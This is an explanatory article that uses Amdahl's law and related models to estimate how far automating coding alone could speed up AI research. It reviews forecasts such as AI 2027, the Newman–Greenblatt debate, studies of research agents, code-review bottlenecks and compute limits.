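# How far automating coding alone can speed up AI research

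## Amdahl's law and the parts of AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as the scientific and engineering work that goes into making AI systems more capable. Much of that work is programming. Researchers write code to prepare data, train and test models, and keep large clusters of processors busy, and AI systems have recently taken over much of this coding. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its shared codebase by May 2026. If this trend continued until coding took almost no time, how much faster would AI research go?

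The question matters because AI research produces systems that help with further AI research. If automating one activity sped up the whole by a large factor, each generation of models would help the next one arrive sooner, and forecasters worry that this loop could keep accelerating, which they call an intelligence explosion. If research became only two or three times faster, the loop would be much weaker. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a first estimate of the overall speedup from just the share of the work that is coding and how much faster the coding gets.

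### The law and its ceilings

Amdahl (1967) argued that using more processors could speed up computing only so far, against engineers who held that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would have to come from joining many together. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed in production runs went on housekeeping, the work of managing data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve this overhead, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third. From these figures he put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine. This range can be roughly reconstructed by assuming that all other work takes no time. Halving housekeeping to 20 percent of the original work then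 gives a fivefold gain, and cutting it to about 13 percent gives a gain of about 7.5 times.

The paper contains no equation, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 remarked. Later writers supplied the formula, which can be derived from a small example. Suppose a research project needs 100 hours of a researcher's working time, with 50 hours spent writing, debugging and running code and 50 on everything else. If an AI tool makes the coding 30 times faster, the coding takes 50/30 hours, or about 1.7, and everything else still takes 50. The total is 51.7 hours, so the project goes 1.94 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the other 50 hours would remain and the speedup would be exactly 2.

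Letters can now replace the numbers. Let *p* be the coding share, meaning the fraction of working time that coding took before any AI help, and let *s* be the coding speedup. Coding took 100*p* hours and now takes 100*p*/*s*. The rest took 100(1 − *p*) hours and still does. Dividing the old total by the new one, the hundreds cancel:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is the upper limit on the speedup from faster coding alone.

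| Coding share before AI | Overall speedup, coding 30 times faster | Overall speedup, coding free (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |

Within each row, the gap between very fast coding and coding that takes no time is small, except in the bottom row. The numbers vary much more down each column, so the disputed size of the coding share matters far more than the exact speed of the tools. When the share is modest, most of the gain also comes early. At a share of 50 percent, making coding five times faster already gives an overall speedup of 1.7, out of a possible 2. At 90 percent, the same improvement gives 3.6 out of a possible 10, so even faster tools could still speed up the project a lot.

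The speedup also shrinks coding's share of the work. In the 100-hour project, that share falls from half to about 3 percent (1.7 hours out of 51.7), so doubling the speed of coding again would save less than an hour. Anthropic has seen this effect in its own organisation, where human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. The correct share to use in the formula is the one from before the AI tools arrived. A survey of the accelerated team today would find 3 percent, and using that figure would wrongly suggest that automating coding could never have mattered.

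Amdahl's law also takes the project as fixed, so that researchers run the same experiments with the same code and finish sooner. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, lists the fixed split between the two parts among the classical assumptions and also describes Gustafson's law, a variant in which the workload grows along with the machine. There the speedup is (1 − *p*) + *p* × *s*, where *p* is now the share of time that the accelerated part takes after the speedup. Suppose researchers with the 30-fold tool still spend half their hours on coding. They produce 30 times as much code in those hours, and without the tool the same body of work would have taken them 15.5 times as long. Amdahl's figure of 1.9 measures how much sooner a given project ends, while Gustafson's 15.5 measures how much more work fits into the same hours. The larger figure matters only if the extra code is useful, and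 people who expect research to reorganise itself around faster coding are assuming that much of it will be. Amdahl himself conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in the past, though he added that it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

### One turn of the research cycle

AI research involves more than coding. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted their answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. An invented but ordinary project shows how these follow one another. A researcher at a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable models, suspects that sparse attention would make the next model cheaper to train. Attention is how a language model relates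 each piece of a text to the others, and a sparse version skips most of the pairs.

Somebody first has to decide that the question deserves staff and computing power that other ideas could use. Owen's interviewees said this high-level planning takes little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity and hard to automate. The researcher then designs the experiment, choosing how large a test model to train, what to compare it with, and which measurements would count as success. The eight interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this detailed planning is. People already delegate some of it, as when a student carries out an adviser's idea.

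The researcher then writes the code for the new attention mechanism, connects it to the company's training system, and debugs it. If the first version works but wastes memory or processor time, someone has to tune it before it can run at scale. Owen's interviewees considered prototyping and debugging to be among the easier tasks to automate and also among the most time-consuming, which explains why a fast coder looked so valuable to them. They were less sure about performance tuning.

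After that, the job waits for processors that other teams also want, and then the training run has to finish. Meanwhile, people read logs, watch for failures in the cluster, and restart what has crashed. A faster programmer can shorten the run only by writing more efficient code beforehand.

When the results arrive, the researcher has to interpret them. If the sparse model scores slightly worse, the idea may be bad, the test model may have been too small, or the code may still have a bug. Owen's interviewees considered this step, like high-level planning, among the hardest to automate, because it requires deep reasoning in unfamiliar situations and tolerates few mistakes. The team then decides whether to drop the idea, test it again on a larger model, or merge it into the company's main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company, describes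 the same loop from design to integration and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

The interviews date from 2024, when coding assistants were far weaker. The ordering of easy and hard steps has held up better than the interviewees' caution about pace. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

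### Six phases and six levels

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks, and for the United States they rely on O\*NET, a database describing about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to be of much use here; one listed task is analysing problems in order to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposed a finer list for frontier companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compiled more than sixty tasks from published literature and brainstorming and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI has since sorted its researchers' use of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own) by the same scheme, and glosses the phases as follows:

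- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Epoch AI divides each phase into concrete tasks. The Run phase, for example, consists of monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service reliable for users. Epoch AI split a task when AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. Coding is spread across phases. Most of it falls under Build, but researchers also write scripts to launch and monitor runs, and code to plot the results. Build also includes datasets, so an estimate of coding's share based only on that phase would miss some coding and include some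 other work.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted this scale for its own measurements and labels the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The right-hand column below applies the levels to one task, writing the code for the sparse-attention test.

| Level | Role of AI in the task | In the sparse-attention project |
|---|---|---|
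| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes every line |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polish; the work itself stays the same | The researcher asks for the name of a function |
| AL2, assists | Real speedups on parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything | AI fills in routine functions |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI writes whole modules, one request at a time |
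| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for sparse attention and checks what comes back |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The code reaches the training system without a person guiding it |

*AI is now building AI*, Raj's press report of September 2026, says that by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved.

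That 26 percent is not a valid value for *p* in Amdahl's formula, where it would give a ceiling of about 1.35, because the levels record who does the work and don't measure the time saved. Work at AL2 and AL3 also goes faster than it used to, and a task at AL4 can still take many human hours if the checking is slow. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and also counts it as a weakness that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need some of the tasks on it, such as writing a memo of key findings for colleagues.

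### The superhuman coder

Estimating the effect of automating coding alone requires a definition of fully automated coding. The most widely discussed one comes from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress with a set of supporting forecasts. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using no more than 5 percent of its compute budget. The agents must also complete the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

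For a company with 200 research engineers this means 6,000 agents, each finishing in one hour what takes the best engineer thirty. The full wording, which a critique titled *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* reproduces, clears up two points. Speed refers to the time a task takes, so an agent could qualify by making fewer false starts without "thinking" 30 times faster. And the agents must handle coding in any human researcher's area of expertise, which rules out a system that excels only at, say, web programming. (A companion document, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, counts the agents against "human researchers" instead of research engineers, which would make for a larger number at most companies.)

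Multiplying 30 by 30 gives 900 times the coding output of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best engineer. Under Amdahl's law, raising the coding speedup from 30 to 900 makes little difference to the overall speedup when coding is a middling share of the work. If coding is 50 percent of the work, the overall speedup rises from 1.94 to 2.00. Even at 90 percent, it rises only from 7.7 to 9.9. The 900-fold figure also assumes that the coding can be divided among many agents working at once, which is often doubtful for a single experiment.

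The definition explicitly excludes coming up with ideas and setting priorities. In the sparse-attention project, a superhuman coder would write, debug and tune the mechanism within minutes or hours. It would not have to propose sparse attention or judge how high a priority the idea should be. Writing the script that plots the disappointing score counts as coding, but interpreting the score does not. The next milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything that the best human researcher does. Still, AI 2027 forecasts that the superhuman coder would speed up R&D fivefold. With coding 30 times faster, Amdahl's formula would give that speedup only if coding made up about 83 percent of the work.

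### Coding speedup, researcher uplift, R&D speedup

"AI makes research five times faster" can mean at least three different things, and the sparse-attention project shows how they differ. Suppose the project takes 100 hours of the researcher's working time, including 50 hours of coding, and another 100 hours of waiting in the queue and running on the cluster. An AI tool then makes coding 30 times faster and helps with nothing else.

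The coding speedup is 30. It describes how much faster a given piece of coding gets done.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output across coding and all other work. Here it is 1.9, because work that used to take the researcher 100 hours now takes 51.7.

The R&D speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of the company's AI progress, which depends on compute as well as labour. If the company's progress consisted of such projects done one after another, each would now take 151.7 hours instead of 200, and the R&D speedup would be 1.3. Real companies run many projects side by side, and researchers fill the waiting time with other work. They then want to run more experiments, and the limit becomes how many the cluster can run at once. One of the main disagreements about automated research is how tight that limit is.

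The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes between accelerating labour and accelerating AI progress. Labour acceleration is close to researcher uplift. AI accelerates labour fivefold if it is as useful to the company as having its employees run five times faster. The essay notes that this need not make AI progress five times faster, since labour is only one of the inputs.

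Uplift can also change while the coding speedup stays the same. Suppose the tool speeds up analysis too, cutting it from 15 hours to 7.5. The coding speedup is still 30, but uplift rises from 1.9 to about 2.3. A company that credited all of that uplift to automated coding would overestimate coding's contribution. This matters for any estimate of what automating coding alone can do, because the systems that now write code also help people read results and plan experiments.

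Part of the confusion is innocent, because all three quantities are expressed as "times faster" and are close together for weak tools. In the project above, a tool that speeds up coding by a factor of 1.2 gives an uplift of 1.09 and an R&D speedup of 1.04, while one that speeds up coding by a factor of 30 gives an uplift of 1.9 and an R&D speedup of 1.3. The coding speedup is also the easiest of the three to measure. A company can count code from its own records, but progress in AI has no agreed unit, and nobody can observe how the same company would have done in the same year without AI. OpenAI says of its own figures that code output and experiment counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind them.

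Three figures in Anthropic's June report are easy to mistake for the wrong quantity. The largest, 52, comes from a standing test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and rewrites it to run as fast as possible. By April 2026, the rewritten code ran about 52 times faster than the original. This figure measures how fast a program runs, so it is none of the three quantities, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The second figure, 8, is the factor by which the typical engineer's merged code per day grew between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It is the closest to a coding speedup, but it counts lines, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The third figure, 4, is the median answer when Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they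 would have without any AI. This figure estimates researcher uplift, and Anthropic expects the true value to be somewhat lower.

None of the three is an R&D speedup. Taken at face value, a fourfold uplift would cut the labour in the sparse-attention project from 100 hours to 25 but leave the 100 hours of cluster time unchanged, so the project would finish 1.6 times as fast.

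## The view that work other than coding caps the gain

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster research can go. Research can go 25 times as fast only if that work took up no more than 4 percent of the original time, and 2,000 times as fast only if it took up no more than 0.05 percent, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. People who expect only a modest gain from automated coding think the real share is far larger.

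### Newman's objection to AI 2027

Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI made this case in 2025 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. AI 2027's forecasters had estimated how long each step towards superintelligence would take if people did all the research, and Newman added their median estimates up to well over a century. The forecasters cut this to a few years by assuming that AI would speed up the work fivefold at the superhuman coder stage, 25-fold at the superhuman AI researcher stage, and eventually 2,000-fold. Newman objected that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the process.

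Newman doubted that it would, because the details are so unlike one another. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety, and do "vibe checks", in which staff informally try out a new model to judge its answers. He expected the list to grow as models moved into fields such as legal analysis and business planning, each of which might need its own experts to produce training data and judge outputs. He argued that a company that cannot tell whether a model's answers to a fuzzy question have improved will struggle to improve them quickly, however much of its other work it has automated.

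In the comments below the essay, he gave a numerical example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. A tool that only codes leaves much more than 1 percent of the work untouched, so its maximum speedup is far lower.

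AI 2027's forecasters had anticipated this objection, arguing that better-chosen experiments could make up for slow implementation. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI systems will probably acquire long after they can implement experiments. He also proposed a test: his objection would look weak if AI gave at least a modest boost to a steadily widening range of research tasks, while the forecast would look too optimistic if AI gave a large boost to a fixed set of tasks and still needed close human supervision.

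### The exchange with Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. In it, a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians run at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematics also consists of many different activities, yet Greenblatt expected progress to speed up more than 1,000-fold, because the copies could do everything the originals could. Newman's reasoning seemed to apply just as well to this case, so it had to be missing something.

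Greenblatt traced the problem to how the milestones are defined. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do everything the best human researcher does, and faster, so no part of the job is left at human speed. Greenblatt thought only a shortage of compute could then hold research back, so anyone objecting to the later speedups would have to argue from compute.

Newman countered that even many fast agents might be worth little if they chose experiments badly. Greenblatt pointed out that such agents would not yet have reached the milestone. He suggested that Newman's real disagreement was about either how long the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take or how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. Newman agreed that this described his objection fairly well. He wrote to one of AI 2027's forecasters that "my statements about Amdahl's Law primarily hinge on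 my misunderstanding of the milestones". He blamed part of the confusion on the term "AI researcher", which had suggested to him a much narrower set of skills.

Greenblatt conceded in turn that the variety of research tasks does matter at the superhuman coder stage, though he doubted that it would change the overall forecast much. He also thought AI 2027's speedups were too high in general.

So Newman's argument fails against an AI that replaces whole researchers, but it still applies to an AI that only codes. A company with a superhuman coder would still need staff to decide what an evaluation should measure, judge whether a new model's essays are any good, and pick the next experiment, all at roughly the old pace. How much these tasks cap the gain depends on their share of the work. Newman asked in the thread how large that share is, and admitted that he knew almost nothing about the answer.

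The cap could also be short-lived. AI 2027's median estimate is that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take 3.4 years of unaided human work. That would take about eight months at five times the normal pace, or about 20 months at twice the normal pace. If the rest of the forecast is right, a low ceiling on the gain from coding would delay the later stages by about a year but not prevent them. The cap matters much more if, as Newman suspected, research skills are many years away.

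### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turned a similar intuition into a simple model of people working with AI agents. A task consists of *E* separate decisions. For a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them, the agent cannot predict what the person wants, and Liang calls these decisions novel. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct mistakes, and divide the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Each of these jobs grows in proportion to the size of the task, which gives

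human effort = (ν + *c*<sub>v</sub> + *c*<sub>c</sub> + *c*<sub>d</sub>) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the average costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing.

In an example based on Liang's simulation settings, a task has 1,000 decisions, 30 percent of them novel, and specifying one decision takes one unit of effort. With a middling agent, the person spends 300 units on specifying, 50 on checking, and 490 on fixing 245 mistakes, for a total of 840. With a more accurate agent that catches 80 percent of its own mistakes, the total drops to about 360. Doing the task without an agent takes 1,000 units in Liang's model, so the first agent gives a speedup of 1.2 and the second 2.8. Even with a perfect agent, the person would still spend 300 units on specifying, which limits the speedup to 3.3. Liang notes that the novel fraction plays the same role as 1 − *p* in Amdahl's formula.

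Liang's main result is that better agents lower the human effort per decision, but total human effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four terms in the bracket fall to zero. Liang acknowledges that the assumptions build in this proportionality and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The result also does not imply a low cap, since the model allows for an agent that cuts the effort per decision tenfold. The cap depends on ν, which Liang did not measure for AI research. Liang only argues that inventing new architectures and training methods is almost entirely novel work.

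Five assumptions support the result, and they fit research unevenly:

- Decisions are independent of each other. In research, one choice often settles many more. Once a team has decided to test sparse attention, most details of the code follow. Liang grants that this could cut the effort of specifying by a large factor.
- Every decision is either novel or routine. Many are really in between, which blurs the result, but any fixed chance of needing a person still adds effort in proportion to the task.
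- Somebody has to inspect the output. This is realistic when a result needs interpreting. It is much less so when an automatic measurement, such as a program's speed, shows whether a change worked.
- People know from the start what they want. Researchers often find out only when early results come in, so they have to be involved more than the model implies.
- The agent does not learn during the task. This holds for current agents, which do not change their weights as they work. Liang considers learning on the job the likeliest way for the model to fail.

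The model therefore describes exploratory research best. Much AI research instead tries to push a well-defined score as high as possible, and for such work, according to Liang's own analysis, human effort can stay nearly constant however large the task gets. The novel fraction can also fall over time, since work that is novel for one generation of models may be routine for the next.

Liang also applies the model to AI systems that improve themselves. Such a system could do the novel thinking itself, and if it thought 100 times faster than a person, it could do a year's worth in a few days. As in the exchange between Newman and Greenblatt, the tight limit applies only while people have to do the non-routine work. Liang adds that running many agents in parallel would not produce insights any sooner, but this is a claim about how discovery works that the equations do not establish.

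### Sound engineering, rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found two cases in which good judgement did not come with coding skill. If the two came together, the distinction between a coder and a researcher would hardly matter. Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had the paper's original authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

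Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and credits for renting processors.

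The agents managed the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People patched one bug in the agent software, granted a one-day extension, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the 11 team collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

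The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a handful of possible warning signals and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

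Two papers is a very small sample. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, so they probably don't come from a quirk of one model or one piece of software. Bias is harder to rule out, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and Newman is a co-author. The result may also soon be out of date. The team could not properly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research, and plans follow-up experiments with newer models.

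The experiment also tested autonomy, which is different from speed. A researcher who checked in for ten minutes a day might have stopped the first agent from settling so early, and would then have got hundreds of experiments for very little labour. Kirgis and colleagues did not try this, so their results show that people still had to supply judgement, but not how many hours that would have taken. They also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these.

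### Twice as many pull requests

Code review is another activity that faster coding does not speed up by itself. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to check before they join the shared codebase) they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

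The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this growth, so He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. This reduced the estimated increase to a factor of 1.46, which they treat as their main estimate. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

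Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label. This is the bottleneck that the cap view predicts. Amdahl's formula treats review as a fixed amount of work, but the company avoided much of the bottleneck by letting people read less of the code and leaving more of the checking to AI.

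It is unclear whether the company lost anything by this. The share of merged changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so quality did not collapse. But that measure misses slow-growing problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule these out. Skipping review may be riskier in research, where an unnoticed bug can make a bad idea look good and lead a team to pursue it.

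The gain in AI research could be higher or lower than the gain measured in this company's commercial software. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. Research prototypes are usually new code, so AI researchers might gain more than the company's average. But the company had unlimited AI budgets and a strong push from management, and He and colleagues regard their figures as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

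Not all AI developers seem to have cut back on human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses repository records from 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests not attributed to AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. However, reviewers in this sample were probably under much less pressure than those at the company that He and colleagues studied, because only 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period, compared with about 90 percent labelled as AI-written at that company.

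### From commits to releases

After a code change is merged, more work remains before the product is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked these later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out assigned tasks on their own.

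| Output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent, which is still far more than the rise in releases.

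Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who review, merge and launch what the tools produce. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number says how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, with zero meaning not at all. Amdahl's formula can be rewritten as the standard economic production function with an elasticity of 0.5. Putting 0.25 into the same function changes it to

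overall speedup = ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*³)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *p* is now the weight of the accelerated input. If both inputs have equal weight and the accelerated one becomes free, Amdahl's formula gives a ceiling of 2 and this one a ceiling of 1.26. The actual model chains several such stages together, so 1.26 is only an illustration, but an elasticity this low makes the cap considerably tighter than the simple law suggests.

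Releases may also be lagging behind, which would make the true gap smaller. Developers may be packing more changes into each release or working on projects they have not yet published. Some newer figures fit this explanation. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), yearly growth in new packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, was 1 percent between the launch of ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025, and 23 percent afterwards. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, it rose from 19 to 123 percent. These counts of published packages don't prove that the agents caused the growth or show how much of the new software is usable.

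Data on use are less encouraging so far. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Slow discovery matters less for AI research, since a team can learn from its own experiment without anyone else downloading the code. But the experiment must wait for processors and then run to completion, and GitHub's records of commits and releases do not capture either delay.

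## The view that experiment compute is the limit

People who see experiment compute as the main limit think that waiting for experiments would hold research back even if labour were unlimited. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a change such as sparse attention will improve it, and training takes computing power. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement tends to need more experiments than the last. A company with a million researchers and a fixed number of processors would soon be running the best experiments its processors allowed, and its progress would then slow.

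The most extreme version of this view leaves labour out altogether. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as

rate of progress ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

where *A* is the current quality of algorithms, *E* is the compute that goes into researching them, β says how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ says how much extra compute helps. The formula has no term for researchers, so even a perfect coder would change nothing. The stated reasons for leaving them out are that the assumption is plausible and that it simplifies the calculation. It is hard to take literally, since AI companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, but milder versions are common.

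### Too few chips or too many days

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names two obstacles to rapid progress on fixed hardware. A company can run only so many experiments in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months.

Suppose a company has 10,000 processors for research, and each test of sparse attention needs 1,000 of them for ten days. The company can run ten tests at once, or about 365 a year. If its researchers already have more tests than that ready to run, faster coding only makes the queue longer. Buying another 10,000 processors would double the number of tests the company can run.

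If each test builds on the result of the one before, the company can complete at most 36 tests a year, however many processors it owns. If coding each test takes another ten days, it completes 18. Making coding instantaneous would double the pace, and further progress in coding tools would add nothing. Extra processors would help only if engineers could spread each run across them and finish it sooner.

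Final training runs involve the longest waits. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 processors.

### Where the compute goes

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 split from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it estimated actual research spending at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into about $5 billion of R&D compute.

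Only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. The total bill of about $6.8 billion therefore splits roughly as follows:

| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The middle row is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on experiments, because it also includes generating synthetic data and training models it never released. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

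Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their finances before going public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These figures measure spending, and experiments probably get less computation per dollar than final runs, because processors sit idle between jobs and while people debug.

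Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to prepare for selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. That includes both experiments and the AI agents that write the code for them, and the filing doesn't separate the two.

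R&D already gets most of the compute, so companies have little left to reallocate. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final runs in 2024 and stopped serving users, it could have increased its other R&D compute by only about half. To run many more experiments, companies have to buy more computing power, and they are doing so quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

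### Two readings of the same decade

How much extra labour can do with the same compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is above one, labour can replace compute well enough that unlimited labour would bring unlimited progress, but if it is below one, progress hits a ceiling however much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

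They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. As an equation,

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*r*)

where *K* is research compute, *H* is headcount, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity. This first specification gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

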